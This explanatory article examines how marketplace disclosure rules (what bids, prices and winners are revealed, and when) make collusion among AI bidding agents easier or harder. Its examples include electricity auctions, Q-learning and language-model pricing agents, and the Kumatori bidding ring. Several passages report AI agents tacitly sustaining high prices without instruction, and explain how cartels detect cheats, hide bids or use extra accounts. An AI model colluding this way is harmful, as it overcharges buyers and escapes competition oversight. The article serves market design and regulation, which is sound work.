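# Designing information disclosure rules in agent marketplaces to make collusion harder

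## Agent marketplaces, collusion and disclosure rules

In an agent marketplace, AI agents bid, set prices, buy or negotiate on behalf of people or firms. The operator sets a disclosure rule, which determines what each participant sees and when. The rule may reveal every rival's bid or only the winning price, name the bidders or keep them anonymous, and release results at once or a day later. Long before AI, economists and competition authorities worried that some disclosure rules help sellers coordinate to keep prices high. That concern has become more pressing now that software makes so many of the bids.

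### Kinds of agent marketplace

In a procurement auction, one buyer invites several sellers to compete for an order. Australia's National Electricity Market runs one every five minutes, or 288 a day. Each generator offers quantities of electricity at ten different prices. The market operator, AEMO, accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough to meet demand, and pays every accepted generator in a region the same price. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a July 2024 staff paper from the AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, reports that the ten largest companies accounted for nearly 80% of generation in 2023.

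Generators may shift quantities between their price bands until just before each round. The Australian Energy Regulator says in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that auto-bidding accounts for the "vast majority" of such rebids by renewable and battery resources. Its definition covers any program that sets part of a bid from predefined instructions with little or no human intervention, so some of these agents may be far simpler than a language model.

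In a posted-price shop, by contrast, each seller lists a price, and buyers take it or leave it. Amazon's marketplace is a familiar example, and sellers there have long used software to set their prices. In a hypothetical case in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several large businesses on an online retail marketplace each deploy a sales agent that not only sets prices but also writes the product listings. Even crude pricing tools react to one another in ways that nobody planned. In 2011 one Amazon seller priced a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, at 1.27 times its competitors' average, while another priced it at 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. With two sellers, each full round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it reached $23 million. The AEMC paper classifies this as algorithmic collusion, but the label fits poorly because nobody profits from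 a textbook at that price.

Advertising exchanges auction space on web pages and in apps. Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ bid in ad auctions on advertisers' behalf, and developers are now building language-model agents to do the same. Platforms increasingly give bidders a forecast to work from, according to *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models as bidders, and such a forecast is a form of disclosure.

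The last kind is one-to-one negotiation. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a classified-ads market in December 2025 in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents haggled in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol and no human sign-off, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Outcomes depended partly on which model represented a person. In parallel runs, the same broken folding bicycle fetched $65 when the larger model sold it and $38 when the smaller one did. Researchers also simulate such markets, as Microsoft did with the open-source environment in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025).

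### Explicit and tacit collusion

A hypothetical procurement market has four seller agents, each of which can fill an order at a cost of 60. The buyer orders repeatedly and will pay at most 100 per order. If the sellers compete, each has a reason to slightly undercut the others, and the price falls towards 60, where no seller makes a profit. If they collude, the price stays near 100 and they make a joint profit of about 40 per order, or about 10 each on average if they win equally often.

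Most outcomes fall between competition and monopoly. Researchers measure where they fall with the collusion index, which is profit above the competitive level divided by the gap between monopoly and competitive profit. At an average price of 80, the four sellers make 20 per order out of a possible 40, so the index is 0.5.

Explicit collusion means fixing prices, bids or market shares by communication or agreement. The AEMC paper's example is two childcare centres in a country town that raise their fees by five per cent after discussing it in a meeting. Tacit collusion reaches a similar result without agreement or communication. Each firm recognises that its rivals will respond to its actions, and the firms hold prices at non-competitive levels by adjusting to one another. Publicly visible information, such as an official price ceiling, can help them settle on a price. The AEMC paper cites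 a 2003 study by Knittel and Stango in which US credit card companies tended to drift towards official price ceilings that were above the market price.

The law usually reaches only explicit collusion. For well over a century, American law has banned backroom deals and expected fair prices to follow, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) summarizes it. Firms that watch each other and price in parallel generally break no law unless someone can prove agreement or intent. Part of the reason is practical, since a court can order two firms to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore each other's public prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) stresses that the law tolerates some forms of collusion because they are practically unavoidable or unverifiable, not because they are benign. The paper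 also presents the opposing view, that an agent which follows a price leader does only what human managers may lawfully do.

Learning software makes the gap a bigger problem. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that overt communication is central to the legal doctrine of collusion, whereas algorithms coordinate through an implicit channel. There may therefore be no messages for a prosecutor to use as evidence.

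A marketplace operator has more freedom than a court because it can write its own terms of participation. In a worked example in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the marketplace automatically suspends agents whose prices rise in step, without proof of any agreement. An operator can also change what the agents see.

### Auction formats

Bidders in an open auction can follow the bidding and respond before it closes, while those in a sealed auction cannot see rivals' bids while bidding is open. The payment rule is independent of whether bids are visible. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* notes that first-price rules have spread in display advertising.

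Procurement often uses reverse auctions, in which sellers compete for one buyer's order and the lowest bid wins. AFARS's *G-1 Definition*, part of the US Army's purchasing guidance, describes an open online version in which anonymous sellers bid the price down until the auction ends, but a reverse auction can also be sealed. Suppose the four sellers bid 64, 70, 75 and 90. The lowest bidder gets the order under either pricing rule, but receives 64 under first-price rules and 70, the second-lowest bid, under second-price rules.

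The payment rule changes how a seller ought to bid. Under first-price rules, a seller that bids its cost of 60 makes no profit if it wins, so it has to guess how far above 60 it can bid and still win. Under second-price rules, its bid decides only whether it wins. Raising the bid from 60 to 70 makes no difference unless the lowest rival bid falls between those figures, in which case the seller loses an order it would have profited from. A seller acting alone therefore does best to bid its true cost, but this does not hold for sellers acting together.

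Auctions with the same format can show bidders different information. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) includes an ascending clock auction with language models as bidders. The price rises in fixed steps, each bidder chooses at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last one left wins at the price where the second-to-last dropped out. An operator could announce each departure as it happens, but in this version bidders see only the rising price and don't learn when others leave.

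### How the agents choose their bids

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action. A Q-learner in the four-seller market would keep a table with one entry for every combination of a situation (say, the last winning price) and a bid it could make. In each round it usually makes the bid with the highest entry, and now and then it tries another at random. Then it sees its profit and corrects the entry for the bid it made:

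$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the bid, $r$ the profit just earned and $s'$ the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one round moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the entry for bidding 90 is 100, the seller wins and earns 30, and the best entry in the next situation is also 100. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bracket equals 30 + 95 = 125, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 102.5. The disclosure rule limits what $s$ can include. If the operator never reports rivals' past bids, a program cannot base its bid on them, although it still learns from its own profits.

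The formula has no term for rivals or collusion. Even so, in a 2020 simulation cited in the AEMC paper, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated learning bidders in electricity auctions and found that in some cases they too sustained such prices, though nobody had instructed them to collude. The two researchers rightly checked the behaviour against several criteria instead of relying on high profit alone, since a program may charge a high price simply because it has not yet discovered that undercutting would be more profitable.

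There is less evidence from real markets. The AEMC paper cites work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29% in areas with only two stations.

A language-model agent has no such table and doesn't need long training in the market. Its operator describes the task in ordinary language and supplies whatever market data is available, and the model returns a bid or a price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why this matters for policy. There was some reason to doubt that firms would use Q-learners, because they often need long training periods and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid those obstacles and can work in many different markets. Unlike Q-learners, they can also read and write messages.

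The agents also fall short of ideal bidding. In the pay-your-bid auctions of *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, arithmetic errors accounted for at most 5% of this shortfall for five of the six models. The models would pass over the best bid even when their own written reasoning ranked it first, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. Predictions that assume a profit-maximising bidder therefore need to be tested on the agents themselves.

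### The four choices in a disclosure rule

An operator writing a disclosure rule has to choose what to reveal (bids, prices, winners), about whom, when, and how precisely. Public bodies write these rules down in detail, so their rules are useful examples. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.217-10 Reverse Auction* (2024) covers reverse auctions in which the US government is the buyer. The EU's directive on public procurement (2014) regulates electronic auctions for public contracts. For Australian electricity, AEMO's *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025) gives the publication times, and the data tables on NEMWeb show what each published bid contains.

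| Rule | What | About whom | When | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reverse auctions (Federal Acquisition Regulation) | Offered prices, and the winner | All sellers' prices without names; afterwards the winner's name only | Prices during bidding; the name after the award | Actual prices |
| EU electronic auctions (EU) | Rank; optionally prices and the number of bidders | Each bidder's own rank; no identities during the auction | Rank instantly | Rank alone is enough |
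| Australian electricity (AEMO, NEMWeb) | Market prices and full bids | Each named participant and generating unit | Prices within five minutes; bids after 4 am the next day | Ten price bands, with quantities for each five-minute period |

The American rule discloses prices to sellers but not names. The European minimum is to tell each bidder only its rank. The Australian market publishes nearly everything, including names, but withholds the bids until the next day.

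That delay conceals less than it seems to, because under the same timetable AEMO publishes each generating unit's actual output every five minutes. According to the AEMC paper, some participants and software companies also "unpack" the network data that accompanies AEMO's forecasts, well enough for a generator to virtually see its competitors' dispatch targets for the rest of the day. A disclosure rule has to be judged by what a capable agent can work out from everything published, and AI agents are good at this sort of inference.

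The answers can also differ by audience. In an American reverse auction, the government sees who made each offer, while the sellers see only prices. AEMO sends certain forecasts in confidence to the wind and solar generators they concern. The AER suggests that generators log the inputs, decision logic and outputs behind each automated bid. Rivals never see these logs. Buyers need to see prices to compare sellers. The AEMC paper accepts this but points out that electricity demand barely responds to wholesale prices, so publishing more about bids does little for consumers. It recommends giving the market only the information that efficient bidding requires.

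Researchers have started to vary disclosure on purpose and measure the effects. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) compares the profits of Q-learning sellers under different disclosure rules. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents in bargaining and in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers submit offers.

In the market with four sellers, the operator could announce after every order that seller B won at 98, that A had bid 99, and that C and D had bid 100. It could publish the same bids without identifying the sellers, or wait a month and publish an average. It could also privately tell each seller only whether it won. Under any of these rules, the buyer and the regulator could still receive the full record.

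## How seeing rivals helps sellers collude, and when it does not

If the four sellers in the example all hold out for 100, any one of them could make more by secretly bidding 99 and taking every order. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms in a concentrated market would like to act as a single monopolist, and argued that they often fail because they have trouble finding out who is cheating in this way. An operator can therefore often make collusion harder by showing sellers less about one another, but secrecy hinders collusion less than one might hope, and in some markets it helps the cartel.

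### What a cartel has to do

A cartel has to agree on terms, notice when a member breaks them (monitoring), and respond in a way that makes the breach unprofitable (punishment).

Sellers in the example can easily agree on terms because the buyer's limit of 100 is an obvious target. Agreement is harder in most markets. Stigler pointed out that buyers differ in how much they order and how urgently they need it, so the most profitable scheme has many prices, and the sellers must agree on all of them. Records of past prices may not be enough for that. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, argue that sellers reach an understanding by communicating their plans and police it by looking at past behavior.

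Stigler focused mostly on monitoring. A discount to one buyer may stay secret, but discounts are harder to hide when many buyers get them. If rivals have a 1% chance of discovering each discount, a seller that gives 100 of them has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that gives 1,000 is practically certain to be. Stigler therefore expected cartels to keep prices up for small buyers while their members cut prices for a few big ones. He made an exception for big buyers that announce what they pay. Governments often open sealed bids in public and reveal each bidder's name and price, which he called "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". A marketplace that publishes every bid with the bidder's name also helps its sellers detect price cuts.

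In Stigler's theory, rivals punish a price cut by matching it once they learn of it, so the cut stops winning business. Later theorists usually assume a harsher punishment, in which the whole group goes back to competing for a while or permanently.

His evidence was weak, as he more or less admitted. For eight steel products in 1939, he compared the average discount from the list price with the spread of prices that buyers paid, and found that the two rose together almost perfectly. He took a wide spread as a sign of poor market knowledge, which let sellers cut prices secretly. But they would tend to rise together anyway, since a product that everyone buys at list price has neither a discount nor a spread. His lasting contribution was the reasoning, which later economists turned into exact conditions.

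### How long a delay sellers can tolerate

Suppose an operator publishes all bids and winners only after a delay. Overgaard and Møllgaard work out how long this detection lag can be before collusion fails. Let $\pi_C$ be a seller's average profit per round from colluding, $\pi_D$ its profit from breaking the agreement while the others still collude, and $\pi_N$ its profit when everyone competes. Let $\delta$ be the weight a seller puts on profit one round later, compared with the same profit now. A seller that breaks the agreement has $L$ profitable rounds before its rivals respond, after which everyone competes permanently. If the operator publishes results immediately after each round, $L$ is 1.

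A seller that keeps colluding expects profits worth

$$\frac{\pi_C}{1-\delta}$$

and a seller that departs gets the high profit for $L$ rounds and the competitive profit ever after:

$$\frac{(1-\delta^L)\,\pi_D + \delta^L\,\pi_N}{1-\delta}$$

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta^L \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}$$

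In the example, $\pi_C$ is 10 and $\pi_N$ is zero, while $\pi_D$ is nearly 40 because a seller that bids just under 100 wins every order. The right-hand side is about (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 for a lag of two rounds and 0.729 for a lag of three, so extending the lag from two rounds to three makes the cartel unsustainable.

Collusion can survive a longer lag when there are fewer sellers. With two sellers, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, since each already has half the profit and gains less by taking the rest. At the same $\delta$ of 0.9, two sellers can sustain collusion with a lag of up to six rounds, while ten sellers can do so with a lag of only one.

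In the example, a cartel with weak monitoring can't save itself by lowering its price, because that shrinks the gain from cheating and the profit from colluding in the same proportion. At a price of 80, a colluding seller makes 5 and a cheating one makes 20, so the ratio is still 0.75. Stigler thought that a price not far above the competitive one would help such a cartel by giving its members less reason to cheat. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that in other kinds of market, such as those where firms choose how much to produce, partial collusion can sometimes survive when full collusion cannot.

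The effect of a three-round delay depends on how long each round lasts. If 5% annual interest is the only reason to discount the future, $\delta^L$ stays above 0.75 for just under six years, however many rounds fit into that time. A day's interest at that rate is about 0.013%, so interest alone would not make the overnight delay in Australia's electricity market a deterrent.

Sellers also discount the future because the arrangement may not last. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024), a study of a Japanese bidding ring, sets the yearly weight at 0.9, which combines interest of about 2% with a chance of about 8% each year that the cartel breaks down. At that weight, the four sellers could still collude with a lag of about 2.7 years. A three-round delay is enough to break collusion at a weight of 0.9 per round only because that weight implies roughly a one-in-ten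 chance, every round, that there is no next round worth waiting for. The buyer may leave, a new seller may enter, or an owner may replace its agent with one that behaves differently. So an operator has to judge a delay against how likely the relationship is to end or change before the rivals find out. Even a year could be a short delay among the same four suppliers, while an hour could be long in a market where agents come and go all day.

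Patchy information has a similar effect to late information. Suppose that rivals learn of each departure at once, but only with probability $q$, and otherwise never learn of it. Overgaard and Møllgaard show that collusion then requires

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{(\pi_D-\pi_C)+q\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}$$

For the four sellers, the required weight is 0.75 if they catch every departure, 0.86 if they catch half and 0.97 if they catch one in ten. Software agents that trade every few minutes could easily exceed even 0.97, as long as they expect to keep meeting the same rivals.

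These conditions establish only that a collusive arrangement would be stable if the sellers reached one, not that they will reach one. Competing in every round is also stable at any value of $\delta$, so the sellers still need some way to reach the more profitable arrangement.

### What a seller learns from losing

Even if an operator published nothing, each seller would still have to know whether it had won, and that alone is evidence of whether rivals are secretly cutting prices. Stigler's basic method for spotting a price-cutter is to look for a firm getting business that it would not otherwise get, because a secret discount is pointless unless it moves customers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) explains the reasoning with a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may blame luck, but a player who loses 400 out of 1,000, when 300 losses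 were expected, will conclude that the die is unfair.

Suppose that everyone in the four-seller market bids 100 and the buyer picks a winner at random, so each seller wins one order in four on average. The chance of a seller losing ten in a row is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6%, and it falls below 1% at seventeen in a row. A cheat that takes every order has perhaps ten or fifteen rounds before the others become suspicious, even if the operator tells them nothing. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the cartel can tolerate a lag of only two rounds, so secrecy makes collusion hard to sustain. If $\delta$ is 0.99, it can tolerate 28 rounds, and the sellers will probably catch the cheat in time.

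A cheat can undercut just often enough to win half of the orders. Each of the other three sellers then still wins about one order in six, and runs of ten losses become only moderately more common (16% instead of 5.6%), so one seller's own record is weak evidence of cheating. But the three honest sellers can pool their records. If nobody cheats, they together win three orders in four on average, and the chance that none of them wins any of four consecutive orders is 0.4%.

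Stigler calculated how much pooling sales records helps colluding sellers detect a price-cutter. In a market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, where 90% of buyers normally return to the same seller, a price-cutter could raise its sales by about 50% without alarming any rival that looked only at its own losses. If the nine rivals combined their records, the limit fell to about 29%. However, one of the firms supplying the records may be the cheat. A marketplace operator that announces the winner of every order removes this problem by giving all the sellers accurate pooled records.

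Some collusive schemes need hardly any data. In bid rotation, sellers take turns to win while the others bid to lose. A seller that loses when it was due to win knows immediately that something is wrong, without analyzing many rounds of data. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, mention rotation as a scheme that sellers might enforce perfectly for this reason. Hiding the winner's name may keep the cheated seller from knowing whom to blame, but that seller can start a price war anyway.

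### Price wars that nobody caused

A seller that retaliates after ten straight losses will sometimes punish rivals for its own bad luck. Green and Porter show that such mistakes need not destroy a cartel and can be part of how it works.

In their model, firms choose how much to produce in each period. They see the market price but not each other's output, so they cannot tell whether a low price was caused by a firm overproducing or by weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted output that keeps prices high. When the price drops below the trigger, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting output.

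In this model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. After a price drop, the firms can work out that weak demand caused it, yet they fight a price war anyway. If they did not respond to the low price, each would have a reason to overproduce next time and blame demand. Collusion holds only if the extra profit from producing slightly more is exactly offset by the greater risk of starting a price war.

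In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars keep a cartel going, so a sudden collapse in prices may not mean that the cartel has failed. Observers had usually assumed that it did, and some argued that governments need not intervene in an industry where prices kept collapsing.

Noise does reduce a cartel's profits. In Green and Porter's hypothetical example, a trade association circulates weekly prices, weak demand has a 2.5% chance of setting off a price war in any normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks. On average, about 40 weeks of high prices are followed by ten weeks of low ones, which is close to what Porter estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s. If the four sellers in the running example charged 100 for 40 weeks and 60 for ten, the buyer would pay 92 on average, and the collusion index would be 0.8 instead of 1, a modest improvement for the buyer. A later section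 covers experiments that test whether collusion between algorithms survives noise in the same way.

The model applies only when the industry is stable, firms compete only through how much they produce, each firm's only private information is its own output, and the signal they watch is unreliable. Green and Porter say that their assumptions rule out a market with few transactions and public announcements of each, such as contracts awarded by sealed bid. When bids are published, sellers don't have to guess what their rivals did. An operator that publishes each result therefore spares its sellers the mistaken price wars that would otherwise reduce their profits.

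### When secrecy helps the cartel

All of this supports Stigler's view that transparency helps cartels. Yet some real cartels have taken trouble to hide information from their own members. In the 1990s, makers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material, met in Italy and passed round a calculator. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so they all learned the total without seeing each other's figures. These firms were already breaking the law, so legal caution is a poor explanation for the secrecy.

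Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, accept that information helps a cartel catch cheats and set the right price for current conditions, but argue that it also helps each member find a more profitable way to cheat. In their simplest example, two sellers must each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each does well on half of the days. With a forecast, both bring whatever will sell that day and have to cut their prices.

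The main result concerns cartels that divide up territory. Each firm has a home market, which it can supply at least as cheaply as any rival, and the firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that better information about rivals never makes this agreement easier to sustain. Under slightly stronger assumptions, it makes the agreement strictly harder to sustain, meaning that the firms must put more weight on the future.

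A hypothetical example with two regions shows why. The home seller in the northern region charges 100 in busy weeks and 80 in quiet weeks, which are equally common. A southern seller that broke the agreement could fill a northern order at a cost of 60. If it can't tell which kind of week it is, it can bid just under 80 and make about 20 for certain, or bid just under 100 and win half the time, which also averages about 20. If it sees enough northern data to recognise a busy week, it can wait for one, bid just under 100 and make about 40, which doubles its gain from breaking the agreement without changing the punishment.

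The proof depends on conditions that remove the usual benefits of information. A firm must always notice when an outsider enters its home market, so it needs no data for monitoring. It must also know enough about local demand and its own costs to set the best price there without data from elsewhere. In the main version, firms know one another's costs, which lets them punish a departure from collusion as harshly as possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a similar result for hidden costs. The proof also requires, as a technical condition, that a signal about one price carry no direct information about other prices. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the conditions "quite special". The four-seller market does not meet them, because it has only one buyer and no territory to divide. A retail platform where sellers specialise by region or product might come closer.

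In the standard models, a cartel can agree to ignore information that it would be better off without. Firms in these models act only on public information, so they can agree to respond to a less precise version of it, and more precise data never hurts them. But if each firm also has private information, nobody can enforce an agreement to ignore what that firm alone knows. This difference is the main source of the disagreement with the older theory, and private information seems the more realistic assumption for sellers of any kind.

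In one example, firms do not always notice an intruder, and more precise information helps them both detect intruders and plan their own departures from the agreement. Collusion is equally hard with no information and with full information, and easier anywhere in between. An operator that starts with a fully transparent market and blurs the data a little could therefore help a cartel. How much blurring helps the cartel most depends on how long market conditions last. If demand in one round does not help predict demand in the next, past data is useless for planning a departure, and the cartel does best with full transparency. If demand changes slowly, the cartel does better with vaguer data.

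Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that secrecy can be essential in a market where demand and costs never change, but they prove this only for $\delta$ between 0.148 and 0.149, so I would put little weight on it. The territorial result deserves more weight, because several European cartels divided markets while keeping their data deliberately vague. Makers of copper plumbing tubes, for example, at first compiled a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries by country. From 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, while appointed market leaders watched over each national market.

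Even there, the theory fits imperfectly. National certification labels made foreign tubes easy to spot, as the theory requires, but the evidence for the labels runs only to 1995, three years before the switch to totals. Across all the cases, three of the four cartels that relied heavily on vague data also divided markets, compared with ten of the other twenty. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that none of these correlations is statistically significant. Firms may also have preferred totals because they were more willing to report honest figures if rivals would not see them.

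Sellers can sustain collusion with only aggregate data, so the absence of detailed sharing does little to show that they aren't colluding. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *Study offers new view of how cartels work*, that firms under investigation have used the older theory as a defence, arguing that they could not have been colluding because they "weren't sharing so much information".

### The Kumatori bidding ring

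Secrecy can also help in settings other than territory. In the town of Kumatori, Japan, local builders rigged sealed first-price reverse auctions for public works. They took turns winning, and on ordinary jobs the runner-up's bid exceeded the winner's by an average of only 0.9% of the town's maximum price.

In August 2006 the town auctioned the rebuilding of a public housing complex called the Obara Residences. The maximum price was 657 million yen (about $6.6 million), about 17 times the size of the jobs these builders usually bid for, so a bidder could make much more than usual by cheating on the ring. The ring had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win, and it took precautions against the other four bidders. An employee of the builders' association collected their copies of the project plans right after the town's briefing, so that they could not estimate the cost, and returned them only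 the day before the auction. On the day of the auction, an intermediary showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen, but nobody told them what Imakatsu would bid. Imakatsu won with a bid of 630 million yen, and the others bid between 705 and 723 million.

Kawai and colleagues explain why the gap was so wide. Suppose a ring member considers undercutting with a bid of $b$ when the job costs $c$. If it knows the winner's bid, it can go just below it and be sure of the order. If the winner has drawn its bid at random from some range, the member wins only if that bid happens to be above $b$. It will stay loyal as long as

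$$\Pr(\text{winner's bid} > b)\times(b-c) \;\le\; \text{value of its future turns}$$

In their calibration, the housing job would have cost about 493 million yen to build. Undercutting a known bid of 630 million would have brought a profit of about 137 million, while future turns were worth only about 83 million to a member at the back of the queue, so that member would have gained by cheating. If every member had known the winning bid, the ring could have sustained a bid of no more than about 545 million. Keeping the winning bid secret let the ring charge the town about 85 million yen more.

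Using a model fitted to the bids, Kawai and colleagues estimate that randomised secret bids could raise the ring's total profits by about 56%, from 525 to 820 million yen. In the model, secrecy raises profits only on jobs with a maximum price above about 211 million yen. The housing complex was the only job above 200 million in the data, so the figure depends heavily on the model's estimate of how often such jobs come up. The account of what the ring did is much more reliable because it comes from court rulings.

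The scheme also depended on Kumatori publishing all the bids after the auction, including the losing ones. A member that tried to undercut Imakatsu and failed would have exposed itself, because everyone would have seen a bid far below the figure on its slip. Kawai and colleagues prove that if the town had published only the winning bid and the winner's name, a ring that takes turns would have gained nothing from randomising. A member could then have tried a low bid, and if it lost, the rest of the ring would not have known.

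## Open and sealed bidding

The Kumatori builders had to take precautions against cheats because the town's auctions were sealed. In an open auction, Imakatsu could have watched for a lower bid and answered it. The usual advice to an operator worried about collusion is therefore to hide bids until bidding closes and to pay the winner its own bid. This advice is sound for a single auction, but it offers much less protection in a market where the same agents meet all day.

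### Why an open auction protects a ring

Robinson (1985) argued in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* that bidding rings are stable in open auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. Robinson wrote about buyers bidding a price up, but the argument applies equally to sellers bidding it down. Suppose the four sellers in the running example compete for one order only and agree that seller A will win it at 100 while B, C and D stay out.

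In an open auction, A offers 100. If B cheats by offering 99, A sees the offer and offers 98. B can keep undercutting, but A will follow it down to 60, where neither makes a profit, so B gains nothing by cheating.

In a sealed first-price auction, A has to bid 100, or close to it, to earn the profit from colluding. B can bid 99, win the order and make 39, and A finds out only when the auction is over. A could protect itself by bidding just above 60, but then it would make almost no profit. The ring fails unless the sellers have some other way to hold B to its promise.

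Open bidding makes collusion easier than sealed bidding because it shortens the detection lag $L$, the number of profitable rounds a cheat gets. As calculated earlier, the four sellers can collude if $\delta^L$ is at least 0.75. In an open auction, A responds before the cheat has earned anything, so $L$ is zero and $\delta^L$ equals 1, however little weight the sellers put on the future. The ring can therefore hold even among sellers that will never meet again. Sealed first-price bidding raises $L$ to at least one, which prevents such sellers from colluding.

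Secrecy achieves this only with the right payment rule. In a sealed second-price auction, A can bid its true cost of 60 while the others bid 100, and A wins and receives 100. If B bids 99, it still loses and only reduces A's payment to 99. To win, B would have to bid below 60, and it would be paid A's bid of 60 and make no profit. A sealed second-price auction therefore protects a ring about as well as an open one does.

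B gains nothing by cheating in an open auction if A responds, but it also loses nothing by trying, and A might be slow to respond or give up early. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, point out that open auctions have many equilibria and that the ring collapses in plenty of them. Robinson's argument therefore shows only that a ring can survive in an open auction.

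### Evidence from laboratories and timber sales

Hinloopen and his colleagues tested the argument on 144 students, half in each format. In every round, groups of three bid for an item worth between 20 and 70 points to each person, and all three knew one another's values. The software showed them a non-binding agreement that only the person with the highest value would bid. At least one of the other two broke the agreement in 92% of sealed first-price auctions and 68% of open ones. The rates were the same in a second study that kept each group together throughout.

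The difference in prices was larger. Competition would normally push the price up to about the second-highest value in the group. The sealed auctions raised 98% of that amount on average and the open auctions only 58%, mostly because the price was zero whenever a ring held. However, the person who valued the item most won only 78% of the sealed auctions, where bidders had to guess what the others would do, compared with 93% of the open ones.

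These rings were artificial, since the experimenters set up the agreement and made every value public. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira, 2011) studied real timber sales by the US Forest Service, in which sawmills bid against small logging firms. Sealed sales attracted more loggers, and loggers won more of them. In the northern forests of Idaho and Montana, sealed sales raised roughly 10% more for comparable timber, whereas in California the two formats raised about the same. In the paper's model, competitive bidding could not explain the whole northern gap, but mild collusion among the mills in open sales could. The evidence for collusion is indirect, and part of the benefit of sealing came from attracting small bidders, which had a better chance of winning when strong rivals could not see and answer their bids.

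### Rings that can enforce their deals

Robinson's argument depends on ring members being free to cheat. If they can make binding deals, sealed first-price bidding loses most of its advantage.

In *Collusion and Information Revelation in Auctions*, Llorente-Saguer and Zultan ran an experiment in which 192 participants bid in pairs for an item worth between 0 and 100 to each of them. In half of the sessions, one bidder could first offer the other a bribe to stay out, and an accepted bribe was binding. Theory still predicted that first-price rules would prevent collusion, but for a subtler reason than Robinson's. A small bribe suggests that the item is worth little to the bidder offering it, so a rival who rejects the bribe expects weak competition and bids low. A bidder who values the item highly would therefore offer a tiny bribe to look weak and win the auction at a low price. Because every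 bidder has this reason to mislead, the theory predicts that nobody offers a bribe.

The participants offered bribes anyway, and 42% of auctions ended in collusion under both first-price and second-price rules. The possibility of bribery cut the seller's average revenue from 38.9 to 19.0 under first-price rules and from 33.9 to 19.0 under second-price rules, which eliminated the first-price auction's usual revenue advantage.

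Failed negotiations also did harm, but only in first-price auctions. When bidders did not reach a deal, the seller received an average of 33.0, compared with 38.9 in sessions without bribery. The bidder with the lower value also won more often, in 18% of cases instead of 11%. People who rejected a bribe tended to have high values and face rivals with low ones, so they bid cautiously and sometimes lost. Failed negotiations changed little in second-price auctions, because a bidder's best strategy there is to bid its true value whatever it believes about its rival.

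Other experiments suggest that enforcement matters more than the format. Hinloopen and his colleagues describe a study by Agranov and Yariv in which bidders could talk beforehand and transfer money afterwards. Prices were often very low and did not differ significantly between first-price and second-price rules. However, Hu, Offerman and Onderstal (2011), in *Fighting collusion in auctions*, found that the "Amsterdam" auction reduced collusion even though their experiment enforced the ring's agreement. This format pays the highest losing bidder a premium for pushing up the price, which gives bidders a reason to compete even when they don't expect to win.

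### What a ring needs to see

Real rings often share the proceeds after the auction, with only the winner paying the other members. If A wins at 100, for example, it can keep 10 and give 10 each to B, C and D. But A can easily cheat by registering a second account, winning with it, telling the others that an outsider won, and keeping all 40.

Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, work out which disclosures protect a ring from this trick in open and second-price auctions. If the operator publishes the registered accounts with their owners' names, the other members can see that the new account belongs to A. If it publishes only account numbers, a ring that includes every seller can still detect the cheating by counting, because four sellers would have five accounts. The count is much less useful to the ring if some accounts may belong to real outsiders.

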